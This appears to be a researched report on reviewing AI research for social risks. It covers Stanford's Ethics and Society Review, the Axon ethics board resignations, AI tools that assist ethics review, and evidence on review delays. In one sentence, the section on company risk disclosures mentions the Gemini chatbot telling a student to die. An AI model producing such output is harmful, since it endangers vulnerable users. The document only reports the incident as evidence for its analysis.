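In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested when AI helps a group brainstorm. They first designed their tool with 28 people in five workshops. Participants disliked an early version that offered its own ideas at intervals, and one called it patronising. The final version helped only when asked. It could give hints, refine or group the team's ideas, and find related incidents.

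Ten more workshops followed, with 54 people. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four considered a medical system that monitors and allocates kidneys. Half of the teams had the AI tool. Some teams followed a structured method, either tracing chains of consequences from the system or imagining what a particular stakeholder would think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams had only a blank canvas. Each team listed benefits and risks and proposed mitigations. Five raters from a pool of 90 people with legal or AI engineering jobs then scored every idea.

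| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and mitigations | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Risks alone | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Novelty of risks (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Comfort with using or recommending the system (1–5) | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

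For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and raters found their risks more plausible and more severe but no more novel. For the kidney system, the increase was 41% based on the counts, although Govers and colleagues put it at 22% in their text. Teams with AI identified risks more specific to the kidney system and proposed somewhat more effective mitigations, but most other scores hardly differed. The researchers conclude that AI helps most when people know enough about a subject to build on its suggestions.

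Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant noticed that people under time pressure became less critical of its answers. The risks the AI suggested were mainly about what the model could do, while people thought more about slow effects on society. A team should therefore make its own list first and then use AI to look for gaps and past incidents.

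The last row of the table should worry a review panel. People who had used AI were more comfortable about using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend, even though their teams had listed more risks. They were also less anxious and more confident. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it may be if the teams had found good mitigations. It could also mean that a long, tidy list of risks reassures people more than it should.

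The experiment had only one team for each combination of system, method and AI condition, so a single lively team could account for much of any difference between conditions. The tool used GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so the weak results for the kidney system may not hold today. The raters judged whether a risk sounded plausible, so their ratings don't show whether it would occur.

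### Whether the predictions come true

No published study appears to have compared the risks predicted in AI research proposals with what happened later. The closest evidence comes from the reports in which companies registered with the US securities regulator must tell investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the company involved had disclosed that kind of risk before the incident and in its next report.

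Companies had disclosed the kind of risk beforehand in 45% of cases, and in half they disclosed it neither before nor after. Their reports covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. Google's parent company had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not before changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

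These figures are a poor measure of foresight. Companies only have to report what matters to investors, so they may have foreseen a harm without having to disclose it. A general warning about a company's AI could also count as a correct prediction. And because the study starts from incidents, it cannot show how many warnings were not followed by one.

Jackson and Scott propose a new type of paper, the "outcome review", to check whether the predictions and promises in earlier research came true. Stanford could try this with its oldest proposals, some of which are now six years old. Researchers who had not seen the risk statements would find out what became of each project, and others would compare their findings with the original predictions.

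The comparison would have a similar problem to the school dropout model. If a panel warns that a tutor will neglect struggling students and the team fixes the fault, the harm never occurs and the warning looks like a false alarm. The reviewers would need to record what each team changed as well as what it predicted. Many projects will also have ended as a paper that nobody used, which gives little evidence of whether the forecast was sound. The clearest cases would be harms that occurred without the team or the panel having mentioned them, since there was no warning that could have led the team to change the design.

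## Running the panel, deciding and following up

A forecast of harm affects a project only if someone reads it, asks the team for changes and later checks that the team made them. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) assigns this work to a panel of professors, and Bernstein and colleagues describe how the panel handled its first 41 proposals.

### How a proposal goes through Stanford's review

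1. The funding programme judges the scientific merit of all the applications and forwards the ones it wants to fund, each with its risk statement.
2. At least two panellists read each proposal. One comes from the project's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and the other from a field with a different perspective.
3. Each panellist scores their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments on the risks, the team's principles for reducing them and whether the research design follows those principles. The team never sees the score.
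4. The panel meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores. It then decides which projects to recommend at once and which teams must respond.
5. All the teams receive the written comments. For a team that must respond, this begins an iteration, a round in which the panel asks for changes or answers and the team replies.
6. One of the panel's chairs shows the reply to the panellists who read the proposal, asks for their views and writes back. If emails don't settle the matter, the chair and the team meet.
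7. The ESR sends a recommendation to the funding programme, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

This order saves the panel from reviewing projects that would not have won a grant. But the funder has to leave time for the review and let the panel contact applicants before they officially know the result.

The stress-sensing project went through most of these steps. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering had applied for a seed grant, the smaller of the programme's two types of grant. The panel asked them for specific design features, and one panellist also pointed them to earlier work on telling study participants what researchers had learned about their stress. The team ended up promising to explain the project's privacy features in all its papers.

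The researchers talked to the chair handling their case before they wrote their reply, and made the promise about papers only after a further exchange. The ESR judged the promise and the conversations together appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended the grant.

With only a yes or no vote, the panel would have had to refuse a potentially useful medical tool or accept a statement with nothing specific in it. Iteration let the panel ask for changes instead, although it settled largely for a promise about publications rather than the design features it had requested.

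| First-year result | Large grants | Seed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 6 | 35 |
| Teams asked to respond | 6 | 10 |
| Proposals the ESR finally opposed | 0 | 0 |

Three of the ten seed-grant teams went through more than one iteration. The panel refused no projects, which could mean that it helped every team find a reasonable plan, or that it was too willing to accept whatever a team offered. The number of projects is also too small to show how strict the panel is. A panel that refuses one project in 20 on average would have about a 12% chance of refusing none of 41.

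By November 2024, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on projects worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI says that when no feasible precaution is enough, the ESR discusses with the team why the benefits do not seem to outweigh the risks and then informs the funder. Stanford HAI does not say how often this has happened.

Some researchers found the comments hard to use because they couldn't tell which ones mattered. One engineer got a list of things to think about, with little sense of "how big an issue the board felt it was". The panel's private scores contained some of this information. Keeping the scores private may be wise, since teams could treat them as grades and argue over them, but a panel can easily mark each comment as a condition of approval or a suggestion.

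### Coaching, advice and vetoes

Bernstein and colleagues wanted the panellists to coach researchers, but found that professors naturally behaved like reviewers. Coaching depends on researchers being frank, and a team that expects a verdict has a reason to mention only the risks it has already solved. But a funder deciding whether to release money needs to know whether the plan is good enough, and may not learn that from a coach's suggestions.

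Stanford HAI gives the example of an AI tool that helps doctors make decisions. The team building it worries that doctors will trust it too much, and promises that it will augment doctors' judgement rather than replace it. A panellist acting as a coach would ask how the tool's design achieves this, and might point out that patients with complex illnesses need more of a doctor's attention. A panellist acting as a judge would also have to decide whether the team's answer was good enough. Bernstein and colleagues say that what counts as good enough is an open question.

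A panel could separate the two jobs by having one member advise the team before it submits anything and then take no part in the decision. This would require extra time, so it makes most sense for large projects.

A related choice is whether the panel can stop a project. In Bernstein and colleagues' survey, no researcher moderately or strongly disagreed that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. Of the 16 researchers they interviewed, 11 agreed to some extent, though 5 of the 11 strongly preferred that the panel work with a team before rejecting its proposal. The sample is probably biased in the panel's favour, because the programme wanted to fund all of these researchers' projects and a few had applied partly because of the ethics review.

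Most of the doubters were engineers. One feared that funding decisions would become a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Another thought that if a technology is coming anyway, ethical worries about it make it more important to study. A medical researcher said an institutional review board (IRB) would be in real trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments. The ESR would face no such consequences, so this researcher was not sure how much authority it should have.

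Bernstein and colleagues suggest that if the ESR misses a serious problem, it might publish a short statement admitting it and consider how to do better. That would hardly satisfy the medical researcher. It is better to leave the final decision to the funder, which can weigh the panel's concerns against the project's promise and take responsibility for the result. The weakness is that the funder already wants to fund the project. Requiring it to explain in writing whenever it overrides the panel would make good advice harder to ignore.

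A veto is easiest to justify when the harm would be serious and hard to undo, as with publishing a model that makes a dangerous chemical easier to find. For most other concerns, advice is probably enough. At least one ESR panellist wanted to veto several projects in the first year, and all of those projects later won the panel's support.

### Who sits on the panel and what rules it follows

Professors from the same university are easy to recruit and know the field, but they may also need the applicant's goodwill later. The ESR therefore keeps its first round of comments anonymous and has the chairs handle contact after that. Some older committees must include outsiders. A US biosafety committee needs at least two members with no tie to the institution, as Jordan notes, while an IRB needs only one.

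Two outside members also seems a better minimum than one for an AI panel, because a single school counsellor among a dozen professors may hesitate to say that a tutoring project misunderstands schools. Paying outside members matters too, because professors can count panel work as part of their job and a counsellor cannot.

A funder that cannot run a separate panel could add one or two people to its existing merit review to consider social effects. Stanford HAI suggested this to the US National Science Foundation as possibly quicker than setting up a new body. Two reviewers worried about social effects could easily be outvoted by ten who are excited about the science, so their comments should go to the project team whatever the vote.

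The panel also needs rules for handling cases:

| Rule | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comments | Panellists can criticise a colleague's project freely. | The team cannot ask the critic what a comment means. |
| Written reasons | The team knows what to change, and others can check the decision. | Writing them takes time. |
| An appeal | Somebody can correct a panel that has misunderstood the project. | Well-connected teams may use it most. |
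| A deadline | Teams can plan, and the panel cannot stop a project by doing nothing. | The panel may rush a hard case. |
| Published precedents | Teams can see what satisfied earlier panels. | Teams may copy the wording, and a case may reveal an unpublished idea. |

Whenever a panel asks for a change, it is worth giving the reasons in writing. An appeal can be simple. Where the funder makes the final decision, it can hear the team's objection and ask a panellist who has not seen the case for a second opinion.

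The panel should have to decide by a deadline counted from submission, and the rules should cover what happens if it misses that deadline. For a light review, silence could count as approval, as it does for some test plans under the EU's AI Act. For a full review, it would be safer to pass the case to the funder with any comments made so far.

Precedents help panels treat similar projects alike. Jordan notes that where the rules on risk are vague, IRBs can make vastly different demands of researchers. At Stanford, new panellists receive past proposals with the panel's responses. Some researchers asked for something similar, including anonymised examples of good statements. Bernstein and colleagues think different panellists would probably show a similar level of concern about the same proposal, but had not tested whether those panellists would raise the same issues.

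A panel could test whether its decisions depend on who reads a proposal by giving a few proposals to two separate pairs of readers, which takes little extra work. If one pair clears a project and the other demands a redesign, the panel needs clearer criteria.

### Ethics boards in companies

A company that reviews its own projects does not have a funder's independence. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares internal and external boards. An internal board, made up of employees, can more easily find out what the company is doing, but management can disband it and its members may fear for their careers. An external board is more independent but has to rely on public information and what the company chooses to share. The company may leave things out or bury them in long documents.

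An external board can also make binding decisions if the company agrees to this by contract. The board still cannot physically stop a project, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, at Meta, and it rules on already published posts.

| Board, as described in 2023 | Members and resources | Role |
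|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 outside members and $20 million a year, paid through a trust | Can overrule decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram |
| Axon's former AI ethics board | Outside members, paid $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, with two formal meetings a year | Advised on policing technology |
| Google's external advisory council | 8 members, with four meetings a year planned | Closed a week after Google announced it |
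| DeepMind's review committee | Employees | Oversees the human rights policy and helped shape the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins |

Google's council collapsed after employees objected to two of its members. Schuett and colleagues recommend giving a special committee time to choose the first members and letting the board appoint later ones itself. They also think a company should not be able to remove members for decisions it dislikes. If the board needs too large a majority to make a decision, it may be unable to agree on anything, and the project will go ahead by default.

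Axon makes body cameras and Tasers, weapons that disable people with an electric shock. In 2021 it told its ethics board about a plan to put Tasers on drones and robots. The board spent more than a year on what was effectively a pre-development review of the plan.

The board considered whether Axon should run a narrow pilot study, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. The board took this benefit seriously. It drew up safeguards in case Axon went ahead, including a ban on drones that fire autonomously and a requirement that police get approval from elected lawmakers. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against the pilot. According to the Policing Project (2023), a centre at New York University that provided the board's staff, members worried that some police agencies do not enforce their own rules and that Axon could not properly vet everyone who would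 operate the drones.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Nine of its 12 members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had joined knowing they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before.

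Axon then paused the programme. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes what followed. In September 2022 the company set up a new advisory council, led by an Axon executive, to look at a limited number of products each year. In July 2023 it bought a company that makes drones for the military and police. That September, Axon said it was still exploring the idea but had no Taser drone for sale.

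The same board had earlier persuaded Axon to keep facial recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, so the case does not prove that advisory boards are useless, though it is often cited as proof. The board's advice seems to have worked while Axon was willing to listen. When Axon was not, the members could only resign in public, which they could do just once.

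A veto over the pilot would not have been enough, because Axon announced a different project that the board had never seen. The board would also have needed a rule requiring Axon to submit every weapons project for review before committing to it. But a veto could have stopped the pilot, which four members supported and which might have shown whether officers used the drone in place of a gun or in addition to less forceful methods. Axon estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share its analysis with The Markup.

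Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the board members who resigned, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop". Without that backstop, a company can make its board's advice harder to ignore by promising in advance to answer it in writing and to let the board publish it. The former members published their reasons only after they had left. When The Markup looked in 2023, the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website, and the new council had published none there.

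A university panel such as the ESR also only gives advice, but it is in a stronger position because the funder releases no money until the review is complete and does not rely on selling the product for income.

### Whether AI can share the work

Jordan suggested in 2019 that AI might one day help review AI research. Language models can now read a proposal in seconds, and panels short of time will be tempted to use them.

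Grohmann (2025) describes EthicAlly, a prototype from an Austrian research institution that helps researchers in the social sciences and humanities prepare for ethics committee review. The researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal. The software sends these to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to check the proposal against principles such as informed consent, confidentiality and cultural sensitivity. Within about a minute, it returns a report with suggestions and a risk score from 1 to 5. Claude wrote the original instructions, and Grohmann refined them.

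To test the tool, Grohmann had another AI model write 25 fictional proposals, each with a particular ethical problem. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward. The consent forms were in order, but patients who depended on the surgeon for treatment might not feel free to refuse. EthicAlly identified this problem and recommended that someone else recruit and interview them. It found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. The exception was a plan to encourage homeless people into work, which Grohmann saw as pushing them to conform but EthicAlly treated as harmless. Grohmann accepts that many human reviewers would have done the same.

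The result is promising for a first check, but the test was fairly easy. An AI-written proposal built around one problem may make that problem more obvious than a real proposal would. Every proposal also had a planted problem, so the test couldn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms. EthicAlly mostly checks how research participants are treated, which is an IRB's job, while a pre-development panel is more concerned with people outside the study. Grohmann doesn't want EthicAlly to replace committees, and warns that members may think less carefully if they believe a machine has done the work.

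In a harder test, models had to judge which of two plans was better. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used an AI model to write AI safety research proposals, then had experienced researchers score them. Four researchers reviewed each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident and one proposal beat the other by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

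The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would have done so in 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on a model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

The model matched the experts more often, 69% of the time, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. That implies it matched them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a panel that asks a team for two versions of its plan would be making this kind of comparison.

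The human figure is also problematic, since it is an estimate pieced together from different people's scores and rises to 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model could not search the web.

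In TASTE, as in ethics review, experts read plans for work that nobody has done, no answer key exists, and sensible people disagree. But the experts in TASTE judged how good the research was, not whom it might harm. They also compared proposals with one another, while an ethics panel has to decide whether a single project is acceptable. And because Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, their pairs should be easier to judge than the borderline projects that take up most of a panel's time. A model's 60% on TASTE is therefore a reason not to let it make the decision, but it is little evidence of whether the model can point out a risk that everyone has missed.

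The most useful finding for a human panel may be that researchers agreed more after discussion. Their estimated agreement rose from 53% before they talked to 68% for strongly confident judgements afterwards, though part of the rise came from selecting the confident judgements. Some disagreements turned out to have a simple cause, such as one person misreading the proposal. The ESR discusses only the projects that worry its panellists most, so a low score based on a misreading may go unnoticed. A short call whenever two readers' scores differ by two points or more would catch some of these mistakes.

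It makes sense to let the team run an AI check before it submits, and to let the panel use AI to search past cases and look for gaps after its members have written their own comments. People should make the decision and write the reasons. The panel should also ask permission before it gives a model an unpublished proposal, because some tools, such as EthicAlly, send the text to an outside company.

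### Checking that the team keeps its promises

Once a team has its funding, it has less reason to keep its promises. The authors who dropped their concessions after a conference rejected their papers similarly lacked an incentive to keep them.

Jordan quotes the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of ethics for medical research, which gives a committee the right to monitor a study while it runs. It also requires researchers to get the committee's approval before changing the study plan and to submit a final report. These rules suit a drug trial, where an unplanned change could injure a patient, but an AI team may change its data or model every week and would get little done if it had to ask permission each time.

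The ESR uses a lighter method. Researchers already send the funder an annual report on their grant, so Bernstein and colleagues arranged to ask for a brief update on the risk statement at the same time. The main question is whether the project has changed in a way that calls for another conversation. This adds little work, but a team could make an important change just after one report and not mention it for almost a year.

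A panel can close that gap by agreeing with the team in advance on which changes should bring the project back early. It should also record each mitigation commitment, meaning a specific promise to change the design, data, testing or release in order to reduce a risk. The stress-sensing team's promise could have had an entry like this one, in which everything except the commitment is an illustration:

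| | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Commitment** | Explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. |
| **Person responsible** | The lead researcher |
| **Evidence** | The relevant passage in each paper |
| **Next check** | The annual grant report |
| **Return early if** | The team plans a trial with an employer, starts sending readings off the wearer's device or licenses the technology to a company. |

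The last row protects employees the most because it brings the project back for review when the risk becomes real. Until then, it lets the team change its sensors and algorithms freely.

Some promises need preparation before the team builds anything. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) describe a way for companies to govern an AI system throughout its life, which they tested with a large Finnish financial firm. The team first decides how to measure the system's performance and check that it still works properly, then carries out those checks as a separate task while people use the system. Each system also has an entry in a central register, so the company knows which systems it is running.

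If the AI tutor never records which students were struggling at the start, nobody can find out a year later whether it failed to help them. The panel should therefore ask for the monitoring plan along with the proposal, and check that the team will collect the necessary data lawfully.

The follow-up also needs consequences. A funder could pay a large grant in instalments and hold back the next one until the team has reported on its commitments. For a small grant, it would be simpler to consider the team's record when it next applies. The panel should let a team replace a commitment that proves unworkable. For example, if a team promised to test a tutor in ten schools but only six will take part, the panel should accept a good test in those six rather than push for a rushed one in ten.

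The panel needs limits too. If it can add new demands at every annual check, teams will never know whether they have approval and will learn to report as little as possible. An annual check should cover the recorded commitments and any major changes to the project. The panel should reopen the original decision only if the team has broken an important commitment or there is new evidence of serious harm.

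Responsibility often becomes unclear when the grant ends. The students who built the system graduate, the lead researcher moves on, and a company may take over the software without having seen the project's commitments. The final report should list the commitments that still matter and name who will take them on. If a company licenses the work, the university can write the most important ones into the licence, so that it can still enforce them when the panel no longer controls the funding.

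## What review costs in time, effort and lost projects

Every step of a review, from the risk statement to the annual check, takes time, and a slow or demanding panel may also lose projects that would have done good. These costs are of four kinds: waiting, staff effort, deterrence and distortion. Deterrence happens when researchers withdraw projects, or never propose them, because of the review. Distortion happens when they turn a good project into a worse one that a panel will approve more easily. A panel can reduce one of these costs by increasing another, so it helps to consider them separately, though complaints about red tape tend to lump them together.

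| Cost | How to measure it | How often anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Record the dates of submission, each reply, the decision and the actual start | Fairly often |
| Staff effort | Ask applicants, panellists and administrators to log their hours | Seldom |
| Deterrence | Compare applications to similar grants with and without a review | Rarely |
| Distortion | Ask outside experts to compare the plan before and after, without telling them which is which | Rarely |

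Even waiting time is hard to measure, because it depends on which steps are counted. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed one US study at 14 sites. On average, a site took 45 days to submit its application after receiving the documents, the institutional review board (IRB) took 14 days to approve it, and the site took another 30 days to start. The board's turnaround time, from submission to decision, covers only 14 of those 89 days, but a researcher may blame the board for the whole delay.

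Researchers' replies also take up some of the time between submission and decision. When a Kenyan committee reviewed new COVID-19 studies, it took a median of 19 days to send its first comments, and the researchers then took 24 days to answer them, according to *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees*. A panel should therefore record its own time and the researchers' time separately. Otherwise it may hire more reviewers when it needed to write clearer comments.

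Few people log the hours they spend on review, but email counts give a rough measure of the effort. *Conducting adult social care research in the UK* reports 207 emails about approvals in the lead researcher's correspondence for a single study. The approvals took 27 months, though they included checks by the study's sponsor as well as by regulators.

Researchers who decide not to apply because of a review leave no record. The survey of researchers in Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), for example, could not reach anyone who had seen the form and given up. A funder with several similar calls for proposals could estimate the effect by adding the review to a random half of them and comparing how many people apply, and with what kinds of projects. Applications could rise or fall, since an ethics review also attracts some applicants.

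When review changes a project's direction, people may disagree about whether it made the project worse. One Stanford engineer told Bernstein and colleagues that the panel's strong reaction might lead the team to "flip our whole research approach" towards privacy. The panel would probably call that an improvement, but a sceptic might say that the team had replaced the question it cared about with one that professors would like.

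### What ethics boards for human research show

Institutional review boards have reviewed research for half a century, so they offer the longest record of the drawbacks of prior review. Silberman and Kahn (2011) collected all the primary data they could find on these drawbacks, from 52 studies. They counted a drawback as a burden only if it did nothing to protect participants, which is a sensible test because some delays prevent injuries.

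The studies showed that some boards work much more efficiently than others and that waiting for approval had delayed some projects. Boards that received identical plans sometimes demanded different or even incompatible changes. Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden exists but that the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or to base reforms on. They made an exception for research at several institutions, where review by each local board is likely to be burdensome.

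The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is less cautious and argues from the same 52 studies that IRBs impose substantial burdens without clear gains in protection. It also reports cases from its own interviews in which boards delayed important research by more than a year. In the worst case, researchers waited two and a half years to study a rare disease using samples a biobank already held.

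The university had steered these researchers to an employee who wrote IRB applications for them. The first draft took six months, and contradictory edits then went back and forth through the same writer. The think tank later described the study, without naming it, to an independent board that charges for reviews. That board thought the study would almost certainly have been exempt from full review, and that the process would have cost $1,105 and taken about seven days.

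These cases show how badly a review can go wrong, but not how often it does. The think tank wants researchers to be free to choose their own board, and it reports the cases that support this. But most of the researchers it interviewed would criticise their board only anonymously, for fear of losing funding or harming their careers, so a university's own survey may make its board look better than it is. Universities also pay for IRBs out of general overheads, so outsiders can't see what they cost.

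Delays can harm people who have nothing to do with the project. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments, led to several thousand deaths. Getting a good AI diagnostic tool to hospitals a year late could also lead to deaths.

Evidence on deterrence is mostly anecdotal. In response to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of a book critical of IRBs, a doctor described joining an approved study to collect 3-millimetre-wide skin samples from patients already having surgery. The board required the doctor to read a six-page consent form aloud. Three patients in a row offered to sign but refused to hear the rest, and the doctor quit after one day. The doctor has since worked only with existing records because it is simpler. This case involves both deterrence and distortion, but the board's statistics would show only an approved study.

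Another commenter, who submits a project to an IRB about once a month, had never had one rejected or substantially changed. Simon Whitney, the book's author, suggested that experiences differ because large drug companies have standard procedures that boards know and accept, while small projects with little or no funding use new approaches that raise unfamiliar regulatory questions. Whitney called IRB review "a largely data-free zone" because no national database records which studies boards turn down or whether their suggestions help.

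If Whitney is right, the average delay is a poor measure of how much review deters research. A six-week wait hardly matters to a company that has planned for it, but it could end a project that a doctor is doing on free evenings.

### Whether the ethics board is what holds a project up

Researchers who blame institutional review boards (IRBs) for delays may be overlooking slower steps. David Dilts, who researched healthcare management at Vanderbilt University, examined more than 200 cancer trial protocols from 2001 to 2005. The trials took a median of 171 days to open. The IRB process took 47 days, scientific review 70 and contracts 78.5, according to Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials*. Dilts suggested that researchers notice the IRB more because they have to answer its comments, while somebody else negotiates the contract.

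The IRB process was still wasteful. By Dilts's count, fewer than a third of its steps added value. Staff at one organisation could spend a day printing 25 copies of every protocol and putting them in envelopes.

Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on clinical research practice, disagreed that contracts were the main problem. He cited a month of data from Quintiles, a company that runs trials. Contracts took 121 days at sites with a local IRB and 28 at sites with a central one, while the regulatory process took 157 days and 44. Data from one month at one company is weak evidence, and a regulatory process can include more than ethics review. Dilts's figures come mainly from one cancer centre, so they aren't enough to resolve the disagreement either.

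Goldfarb also noticed that a delay in ethics review can slow contract negotiation, and vice versa. A team that has just missed the IRB's monthly meeting won't hurry to finish its contract, and a team facing months of negotiation won't rush its ethics application. The times for each step may therefore include periods when teams chose to wait because they expected a delay elsewhere.

*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up*, a study of large heart trials, provides better evidence. About half of the sites finished their contracts first and then waited a median of 30 more days for regulatory approval. At sites that got approval first, the contract took another 46 days. So faster approval alone would have started the trial sooner at only about half of the sites.

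### Central boards and rapid review

When several institutions take part in a study, one board can review it for all of them. The Institute for Progress describes a US flu vaccine trial in which sites that accepted a central board's decision got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days at the other sites. Central review created extra work at first because staff didn't know the new process, and some sites still did parts of their own review.

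Even when hospitals share a review board, the first approval can be slow. In *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, a shared board took 11 months to approve a trial at the first hospital, but later hospitals joined in about a month each. Sharing a board would have helped little if the trial had needed only one hospital.

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of a brain injury study across many countries. Centres that needed only local approval got it in a median of 50 days, while those that needed central approval waited a median of 138, which is the opposite of the flu trial's result.

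| Kind of approval | Centres with data | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 10 | 50 days |
| One central approval for the whole country | 16 | 98 days |
| Central approval, then extensive local review at other centres | 17 | 189 days |

The countries differed in much more than their review systems, so the table can't show that centralising caused the delay. It does suggest that a central board saves time only when it replaces the local ones, because otherwise researchers wait for both.

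Many committees worked much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. The UK offered a fast track that reviewed the most urgent studies within 72 hours, according to *Implementing a National Approach to Research Ethics Review during a Pandemic*. The Dutch figures in the table come from *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* and the Kyrgyz ones from *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

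| Review | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, submission to decision | 98 days | 10.5 days, COVID-19 studies only |
| Netherlands, the committees' share of that time | 50 days | 8 days, COVID-19 studies only |
| Kyrgyz committee, expedited review | 15.5 working days | 9.5 working days |
| Kyrgyz committee, regular review | 9.5 working days | 11 working days |

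The Dutch committees worked about six times as fast on COVID-19 studies, so applications must have spent much of the usual wait in a queue or on somebody's desk. But that sample included only 28 such studies, and everyone involved had a reason to drop other work. In *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic*, committee members in several countries reported a considerably heavier workload, so a panel could not treat every project as an emergency for long.

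Expedited review does not always save time. Before the pandemic, the Kyrgyz committee's "expedited" reviews took longer than its regular ones. In *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks*, 12 of 16 research teams used expedited review during the pandemic, but it did not shorten their wait. Ethics review took a median of 50 days, partly because committees met too rarely and did not know this type of research. They also asked teams to adapt their studies to rules written for clinical trials, a clear case of review distorting research.

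### What carries over to AI

Some of these problems come from committees in general and would probably affect an AI panel too. A project run by three universities could face three panels with incompatible demands, so the universities should agree in advance that one of them will review it for all three. Queues would also form. *The Challenges and Lessons Learned Building a New UK Infrastructure* describes a project to link COVID-19 data in which one organisation had only one person who could approve applications, and the wait reached six months. An AI panel needs at least two people who can sign off a light review.

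Unfamiliar work also slows committees down. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, researchers interviewed the heads of ten ethics committee secretariats in Tanzania. Some said that AI studies needed extra meetings and caused backlogs, and that staff had to interpret guidelines that did not mention AI. A specialised AI panel should avoid some of this delay, which is a reason to set one up instead of giving the work to an IRB.

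The length of an IRB review is a less reliable guide, because boards work under federal rules with severe penalties for violations. Between 1998 and 2002, the US government suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities. According to the Institute for Progress, inspectors had concentrated on small procedural lapses, so universities hired full-time staff to document everything. The ESR has no such rules and can change its form at any time. It might lose that advantage if a government made the review compulsory, since IRBs also relied on unpaid professors before the inspections began.

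The IRB figures could also understate the delay to AI projects. Cancer researchers have to complete contracts and scientific reviews while the IRB deliberates. An AI team with a laptop and public data may have nothing else to wait for, so every day of review would delay its start.

### Times reported for reviews of AI

None of the researchers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed thought Stanford's one-page statement needed to be shorter, and one thought a shorter limit would make the job harder. An engineer said the team spent two hours coming up with "bad ways of using this technology". But nearly all the interviewees warned that they would not have time to take part if the process became more burdensome. Among the surveyed researchers who had passed without a second round, 37% would go through the process again only if the funder required it.

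The panel's own effort also seems modest. Fifteen panellists reviewed the 35 small grants, with at least two reading each proposal. If each reading takes an hour and everyone attends a two-hour meeting, the panel spends about 100 hours in total, or about three per proposal, not counting the time the chairs spend writing emails.

The applicants' effort is easier to overlook, because everyone who applies has to write a statement, including those who don't get a grant. Suppose three people talk for two hours and one then writes for two more, or eight hours per application. If one application in five succeeds, applicants spend 40 hours per funded project, far more than the panel does. If the funder asked only shortlisted teams for a statement, it would save most of those hours, but those teams would wait longer and start thinking about risks later.

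At the Mayo Clinic in the US, a board set up in 2022 decides whether software counts as a medical device and recommends ways to control its risks. Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024) report how long the clinic's AI reviews take in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*. Most tools built at the clinic go through a fast track, which takes the team a few hours to prepare for and a regulatory expert 30 minutes to review. A full review often takes about two weeks, including at least one board meeting. The clinic had to add specialists to keep the board from becoming a bottleneck.

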